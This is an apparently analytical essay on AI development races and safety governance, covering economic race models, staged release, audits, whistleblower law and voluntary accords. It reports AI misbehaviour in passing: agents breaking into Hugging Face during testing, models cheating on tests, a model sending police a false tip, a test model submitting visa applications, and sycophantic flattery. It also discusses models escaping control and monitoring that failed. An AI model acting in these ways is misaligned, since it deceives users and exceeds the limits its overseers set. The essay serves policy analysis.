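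### What happens as labs are added

The table assumes that labs divide a fixed hazard among themselves, but the risk still rises with the number of labs because each races harder. It rises by 22 percentage points from two labs to three and by only 6 from three to four. A fifth lab adds no further risk because four labs already use the maximum 95% of their compute for capability research.

If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard, additional labs eventually race less hard, because the prize has to compete with the other business of a growing number of labs and so gives each lab less reason to race. By Gan's formula, the delay hurdle peaks at 8.3% a month with three labs and is 7.5% with two or five. Each of five labs would therefore be as careful as each of two, but the five together would create two and a half times the hazard. His results imply a total risk of roughly 51–60% with two labs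 and 83–90% with five.

In Gan's model, open source removes both forces. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance a frontier that they all shared. The labs would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Gan points out that real releases come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals. The hazard he models is an AI that escapes control, so the result does not address criminals who misuse a published model.

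### When danger makes rivals hold back

Rivals do not always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that watch each other and can change their development speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed fraction of the fastest possible speed. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible.

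A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and falls at rate β as its rival's capability rises. The paper summarizes the danger of racing as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing as costly as it actually is.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not a steady safe pace |
| Between the two limits | Either one |
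| Above (1 − g)α | A safe pace, but not constant racing |

Firms therefore hold back when the danger is high enough to threaten their own profits. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer a safe pace, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.340 if it slows down and 0.345 if it races at once.

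Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to sustain. If firms see each other's models only on release, one that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. When the hazard is between the two limits and would stay below the upper one however far the firms advance, restraint holds only if the delay before the rival reacts is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals usually made the race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose a safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up in response when a rival does. Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI make it harder for each firm to respond to the other in this way.

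*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. When monitoring is perfect and each firm fully trusts the other's rationality, the firms push the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would. When that trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Neither paper compares two firms with three or more.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues vary the number of firms and find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more of them shifts spending towards speed. They also identify a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). Above that size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda, one of the three researchers, explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not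 it took part, so it may as well try to win.

The critical size also matters for policy. Giving each firm more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make the result safer, because they spend some of those resources on safety. This is an argument for having few, well-funded developers and against simply restricting everyone's computing power.

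### Why two rivals could be worse than five

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same three economists, reached a different result about the number of developers. In its model, each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve a developer's odds of winning, but a catastrophe follows if the developer with the loosest restrictions crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance.

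Every developer ends up with equally loose safety standards, because being stricter than the loosest developer lowers a developer's chance of winning without making anyone safer. The shared standard depends only on the developer that values the prize most.

In this model, a sole developer would take no risk because it would win anyway. Having two developers is the worst case if they value winning no more than avoiding a catastrophe. With more competitors, slightly relaxing safety precautions is less likely to decide who wins, but it endangers the developer almost as much.

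Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen. In the milder of Polborn's two examples, the lowest risk that competitors can sustain is 6.7% with two developers and 4.7% with five. In the fiercer example, where small differences in strength nearly decide the contest, it is 42% with two and 38% with five. Polborn's own formula gives lower figures for five developers, 4.5% and 32%, but it tests only whether a developer would gain from loosening restrictions slightly, and at those levels a developer would gain from loosening them more.

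The benefit of extra competitors is therefore modest even here, and it depends on all developers facing the same threshold. Five developers that stop short of that threshold are as safe as one. If each developer instead had its own chance of causing an accident, the added risk could easily outweigh the benefit of greater caution.

### Competing to be safer

Competition can also reward developers for safety. A company choosing an AI agent to handle its accounts has good reason to avoid one that cheats, but it can switch only if another developer offers a better one.

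The risks a developer takes under rivalry depend partly on who suffers from a failure. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that skip safety work move faster but bear the resulting risk themselves, much as a company loses customers when its product is faulty. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that in the Armstrong model, a disaster hurts all firms equally. A careful developer then gets no advantage over a careless one when disaster strikes.

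Some recent events fit the idea that reputation matters. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, less than five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bad publicity may have contributed, but so may lawsuits and OpenAI's own alarm. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's store after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, so some users may have chosen it because of that refusal. Developers also compete for staff. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites a July 2026 statement on pacing AI development, signed by more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies. A developer known for carelessness might struggle to hire some of them.

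Other evidence points the opposite way. Grok 4.7 cheated in half of its runs in the same tests, so competition has not made every developer fix even a fault that customers can notice. Users' ratings favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o. Customers are even less able to judge the risk of a catastrophe, because the product may show no sign of it beforehand. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition is driving a race to the bottom on catastrophic risks, because AI start-ups worry more about falling behind than about rare disasters.

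In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Ord doubts that developers would let safety fall very low. Companies that cut safety work risk either a disaster or a rival's victory, and they have better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or agreeing to publish safety research. These options require some way to enforce the agreement.

A small change to the Armstrong model shows how strong the reward for safety would have to be. Suppose each cut in safety also costs a team customers, whether or not it wins, and that dropping all precautions would cost it a share c of what a working AI is worth. The safety level becomes:

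s = (μ/e)(1/n + c)

If μ and e both equal 1, a penalty of c = 0.3 would make five teams as careful as two teams that face no such penalty. That is a large loss, and customers could impose it only if they could see how much safety a team had given up.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes the possibility that one developer catches another's mistakes. In the earlier calculation, which left out the effect of rivalry on risk, two developers had to catch half of each other's unshared mistakes to be as safe as one. If half of each developer's risk is shared and rivalry makes each 50% more likely to fail, they have to catch 83% of those mistakes. If rivalry instead doubles each developer's risk, they have to catch all of them, because the shared risk alone equals a lone developer's total risk.

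The models also assume that each developer is a single decision-maker weighing costs and benefits. In a real company, the board may be unable to enforce its decisions, and staff may be afraid to report problems. Rivalry can make this worse, as it did in November 2023, when OpenAI's employees could leave for other companies, but a sole developer can also have a reckless leader.

The most important omission from an account based on rivalry may be a sole developer's own reasons to hurry. The company might want revenue sooner, fear that a new competitor will appear, or have a leader who is eager to see the result. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that start-ups can lose their investors if they fail to grow as promised. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres could face similar pressure even with no competitors.

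In Gan's formula, the risk from a sole lab depends heavily on how impatient it is. With his low discount rate, which values each month saved at 0.25%, the lab would behave like labs under a common rule, and the risk would be 5.8%. If it valued each month saved at 5%, it would race as hard as two labs, and the risk would be 53%. A company would be that impatient if it expected a year's delay to reduce what it stands to gain by about 45%.

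### From five firms to two, and from two to one

Reducing five developers to two differs from reducing two to one. The figures below use the examples above, with μ and e set to 1 in the Armstrong model and the milder contest chosen in Polborn's. Their sizes cannot be compared across rows, because each row uses its own invented inputs.

| Model | One developer | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, nobody knows anyone's ability | 0% | 50% | 80% |
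| Gan, labs divide a fixed hazard | 5.8% | 53% | 81% |
| Polborn, milder contest | 0% | 6.7% | 4.7% |

In all three models, removing the last rival reduces the risk more than going from five developers to two. The models differ on whether going from five to two reduces it at all. Removing the last rival has the larger effect because a developer with no rivals and no other reason to hurry gains nothing from a shortcut.

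Two developers may still find it easier than five to slow down together. In Gan's model, when one of two evenly matched labs slows slightly, the other always slows too. With five, the others slow only if the prize is worth more than 15 times what a lab has without it; otherwise they speed up. Even if one lab slows a lot on its own, it achieves only part of what a common rule would. If one of three labs slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut their research only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

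If the two leading firms of late 2026 merged, the new company would still have close rivals, unlike the sole developer in these models. Google was close behind on some tests, and the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier. By Gan's numbers, a three-month lead improves a lab's odds against a rival only from even to 1.25:1, so the merged company would still face most of the pressure to race.

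## What could provide independence without more developers

A second frontier developer could itself cause a catastrophe, whatever protection it offers. Other arrangements can provide some of that protection without anyone training another frontier model, though most need the existing developer's cooperation.

### Releasing slowly and going back

In a staged rollout, a developer gives a new model to a small share of users and widens the release only if nothing looks wrong. CrowdStrike began staging its rule files after the 2024 outage. A developer can also roll back a model by restoring the previous version, which took OpenAI about a day with GPT-4o.

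Releasing a model in stages mainly reduces the harm done between when staff notice a fault and when they fix it. Suppose a fault would harm 1,000 people an hour at full release, staff need 500 cases before they see a pattern, and restoring the old model takes 24 hours. A full release then harms about 24,500 people, while a release to 1% of users harms about 740. But with 1% of users, the first 500 cases take 50 hours to appear instead of half an hour. A developer that went to full release after one day would have seen only 240 cases and missed the pattern.

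Catching rare faults requires a larger first stage. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that occurs in one conversation in a million, a developer needs about three million conversations. If only one affected user in a hundred recognises the fault and reports it, the developer needs about 300 million. A longer trial might not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, because the people in the trial liked it.

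Staged release offers little protection when one user can do the damage, since the first 1% of users may include someone who wants to build a weapon. It also starts too late to help with accidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody can roll back a model whose parameters other people have downloaded.

A developer has to catch faults like these before the first user gets the model, and it can give a separate internal team the power to stop a release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out what internal auditors could examine: the models, the security and monitoring around them, or the company's governance, including who must approve a release and who can override a refusal. The company could staff the audit with its own employees, an outside firm or both.

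An in-house team knows the systems well, but it works for the same managers as the people it checks. Its veto has little force if a chief executive can reassign its members or fix the release date before they finish. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report about OpenAI in the months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to the report, executives pushed for faster model testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks, and the company ignored staff who raised concerns. OpenAI's foundation has a safety committee that can halt a release, but because the committee is part-time, it relies mostly on managers for information.

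### People who can raise the alarm

An outside evaluator who works inside a developer can see unreleased models and talk to the staff who built them, which a rival can't normally do. The METR and Redwood Research investigators had this access at OpenAI, but for only six days and after the damage had occurred. A permanent evaluator could have asked in June why test agents were reaching the internet. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants on this principle, and moves them between sites so that they don't grow too close to the operators.

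AI evaluators have no comparable right of entry, so those who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful. Evaluators who stay for years may also start to share the assumptions of the developer's staff.

Employees see more of a developer's work than any visitor, but they may be afraid to report problems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

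Such rules deal with fear of retaliation, but they can't make managers listen. According to the New York Times, OpenAI's staff did speak up. A warning needs to reach someone outside management who can understand and act on it, such as a regulator or a board committee with its own technical staff.

When developers share incident reports, one developer's near miss can help the others prevent the same failure. The California law gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But Anthropic took more than two months to discover that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that delay.

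The US government is building its own reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the first official meeting of the White House's AI task force in October. One of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is responsible for a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", although the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

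Developers may report less if their reports could lead to lawsuits, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. American aviation partly addresses this problem through NASA, which collects safety reports from pilots and others and removes their names. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Anonymous reporting would be hard to copy in an industry with two leading firms, because readers could guess which firm a report about a frontier model came from.

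### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Two voluntary agreements from autumn 2026 combine several of these safeguards. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) together with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of checks. The Accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

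| Layer | What it is for | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them hacking other systems | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | Form the team by 31 December |
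| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December; no date for finishing the audit |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all the others and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it could in principle have caught what went wrong at OpenAI in July. It also limits what the other three layers can catch. Suppose a developer's controls record 70% of its serious faults, and the internal team, the auditor and the board committee each independently catch half of the recorded faults. Together they catch 61% of all serious faults. Adding a fourth such reviewer would raise that to 66%, while keeping three reviewers and recording 90% of the faults would raise it to 79%. OpenAI had monitoring software in July but was not running it on the tests that went wrong, so an auditor who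 read its alerts would have found nothing.

Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who fails a model may lose a client, and no regulator enforces the result. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other". The four layers don't give any company access to another's models, so the companies would have to police each other much as they do now.

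The signatories will meet regularly to set common standards. That should help the weakest of them, but it could also leave all six with the same gaps, especially if they all hired the same auditor.

Extra checks may not slow labs down, either. In Gan's model, labs required to do more safety work partly compensate by racing harder. According to the Accord, its measures might eventually become law, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start".

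The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its text, published by Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The list does not include the United States, China, Google, Meta or SpaceX.

In its most useful promise, developers committed to mechanisms that can stop their models, "including during training and internal use", which covers the powerful unreleased models that rivals can't test. The signatories will also publish evaluation results, except sensitive findings, in a standard format so that outsiders can compare developers. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers accepted that internal reporting lines must protect their researchers.

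Other passages are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices", so a company could argue that it already complies. The signatories only recognised the value of sharing incident reports and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading firms, have signed both agreements, so a journalist or an employee can at least hold them to their public promises.

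### Keeping a service running

A customer can protect itself against losing an AI provider by keeping a second one ready. It has to test its software on both models, keep both contracts open and know how to switch. How much this helps depends on what the two providers share.

Suppose each provider is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and a customer can switch instantly.

| Share of each provider's downtime that comes from a common cause | Hours a year with neither provider |
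|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| 10% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 44 |
| All | 88 |

If two providers run on the same cloud and the cloud causes half of their failures, a contract with the second provider removes only half of the customer's downtime. That may still be worth paying for, but it is far less than the 99% reduction the customer might have expected. Customers therefore need to ask where each provider runs its models, since even competitors can depend on the same supplier.

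A flaw that two models share is harder to deal with than a cloud provider they share. Switching models works when a service stops, because the outage is obvious. If a model gives plausible wrong answers, the customer doesn't know when to switch, and the second model may be wrong in the same way. Running both models and comparing their answers helps more. If the second model repeats 40% of the first one's mistakes, comparison exposes the other 60%. But the customer pays for two answers every time and needs a person to settle disagreements.

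A plan that works for one customer can also fail when everyone uses it at once. If a provider with 40% of the market goes down and the others can handle 10% more than their current load, they can take on only 15% of the displaced customers. Hospitals would need guaranteed access to that spare capacity, and somebody would have to pay for it even in years without an outage.

A government can also cause several providers to fail at once. When a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, a foreign customer whose backup provider was also American had reason to worry about losing both. SecurityWeek reports that President Macron presented France's spending on its own AI as a kind of insurance against losing access. An open-weight model running on the customer's own computers is cheaper insurance, and no company or government can switch it off remotely. The best open-weight models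 are good enough for many tasks, but because their weights are open, criminals can remove the safeguards.

Succession rules are meant to cover the loss of a leader. For example, Anthropic's founders can name successors in advance. For safety, the most urgent question is who can stop a dangerous model if the chief executive is missing or has just been removed, as OpenAI's was in November 2023. A developer could authorize several people to each order a shutdown, and tell its engineers to obey any of them. These measures don't help if a leader stays and makes bad decisions.

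A company could prepare for its own failure by leaving a copy of its trained models with a trustee, who would keep them running for essential customers. The trustee would need chips and skilled staff at short notice. The stored copy would also give thieves another target, which would slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe.

Finance already has rules for suppliers that are hard to replace. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to consider, before they rely on a technology supplier for a critical function, whether they could replace it. They must also have a plan for leaving it. European supervisors designate the suppliers that matter most to the whole sector, inspect them and make recommendations. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI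 or Anthropic.

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. Since January 2025, the financial regulators' rules have required any supplier the Treasury designates to control changes to its systems, map what it depends on, report serious incidents and plan for an orderly end to its services. The requirement to control changes is the most relevant to an outage like CrowdStrike's.

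Under both sets of rules, regulators assess a supplier's importance to the whole sector, which no single bank can see. A similar list for AI could cover the developers on which hospitals and power companies depend. But European supervisors can't order a supplier to follow their recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using the supplier, but if it has no good substitute, that would cause the disruption the rules are meant to prevent. The rules are designed to keep services running, so they would do little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

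### A single Western project

All these safeguards would be tested most severely if Western governments merged the leading developers into one. A Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (December 2024, updated March 2025) compares a single merged project with several separate ones on racing, security and concentration of power.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar think the gain could be modest, because regulation could also restrain separate companies, and competition sometimes rewards safety. The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 the five largest American developers together had about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. Pooling it could extend the project's lead, which would give it more time to pause at a dangerous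 moment. But China might merge its own developers in response, a large project might be slow and bureaucratic, and a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it hard to pause.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more government help securing them. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. Some of the weak points attackers can exploit increase with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project might have more of them than several small ones.

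Critics replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that each one adds people who could leak secrets or spy. The earlier arithmetic for independent failures partly supports this. If thieves have a small chance of robbing each of five projects, merging them makes theft more likely only if the merged project is almost five times as easy to rob as each of the originals. The case for merging is weaker if the least secure project also has the least capable model, because a thief who wants the best model still has to rob the leader.

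Davidson and Hadshar concluded that centralising is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but stressed that they were very uncertain. They argued that a sole project would have no Western rival able to expose it, would be closely tied to the US government and would have less reason to sell its best systems to others. At worst, a small group could use it to seize permanent control.

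A single project could have rules against this, such as requirements to let many companies adapt and sell its models, publish its risk assessments and stay out of politics. Davidson and Hadshar object that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stops selling its best model loses customers to a rival, whatever its managers intend. If a sole project stops, its customers have no rival to switch to, and the only people who could punish it are officials who may have approved the decision.

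The same objection applies to most safeguards against unnoticed errors. An auditor, a resident evaluator or a whistleblower channel exists because somebody decided to allow it. A developer that expels its auditors at least looks worse than its competitors, but a sole developer has no competitors and so doesn't face that pressure.

But competition is also easier to lose than Davidson and Hadshar's contrast suggests. OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic within days of dismissing Altman. Davidson and Hadshar's case for several projects depends on policy too, since they expect governments to regulate the race between the projects and consider this fairly feasible. So far, the US Congress is at an impasse, and the Accord is voluntary. The best defense of their view is that a government can regulate private companies from outside, whereas it would be part of a merged project and would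 have to restrain itself.

Some critics thought the note's concern was misplaced, because people could wait a few more years for advanced AI if waiting made it safer. The response was that the concern is the imbalance between those who have advanced AI and those who don't, because even a short period of extreme imbalance makes a lasting dictatorship more likely. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, and say their conclusion could change if such risks outweighed the danger from concentrated power. Someone who puts the chance at 50% could accept their analysis and still prefer one project.

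They also think how well either arrangement is set up matters more than the number of projects. A single project might only train and test the basic models, then share slightly weaker ones with private companies to develop and sell. Several projects might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The leader might also have to sell its competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. That would keep some rivals close enough to understand what the leader was doing, but it would also spread dangerous models more widely.

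### Checks that a project could not switch off

Forethought's later proposal, *An international project to develop AGI*, tries to give a sole project checks that its managers could not remove. Several countries would share the monopoly, on the model of Intelsat, the organisation that governments created in 1964 to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project.

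The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The second condition matters because the United States could meet the first alone if companies bought all the shares set aside for later investors. Those shares make up 23% of the total, and companies' shares would carry no votes, so the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the second condition.

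The physical checks would be harder to change than voting rules. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt its trained models and divide them among the founding countries, so no single country could take a stored copy. This protects a model only in storage, because the project has to put the pieces together to run it.

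If any founder could use the switches alone, any of nine people could stop a dangerous model, but they could also stop a safe one. If each founder had a 2% chance per year of stopping a safe model by mistake or out of spite, the chance of a needless shutdown in a given year would be about 17%. In a milder version, each country would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

The proposal's author considers it the best feasible option but has become more hesitant. One reason is that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what its developers intend. Another is that the proposed arrangement may carry greater risks of bad decisions, bureaucracy and concentrated power than well-regulated private companies would. The United States would also have to give foreigners some control over shutting down its most valuable technology, and the proposal concedes that the country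 plausibly wouldn't accept this.
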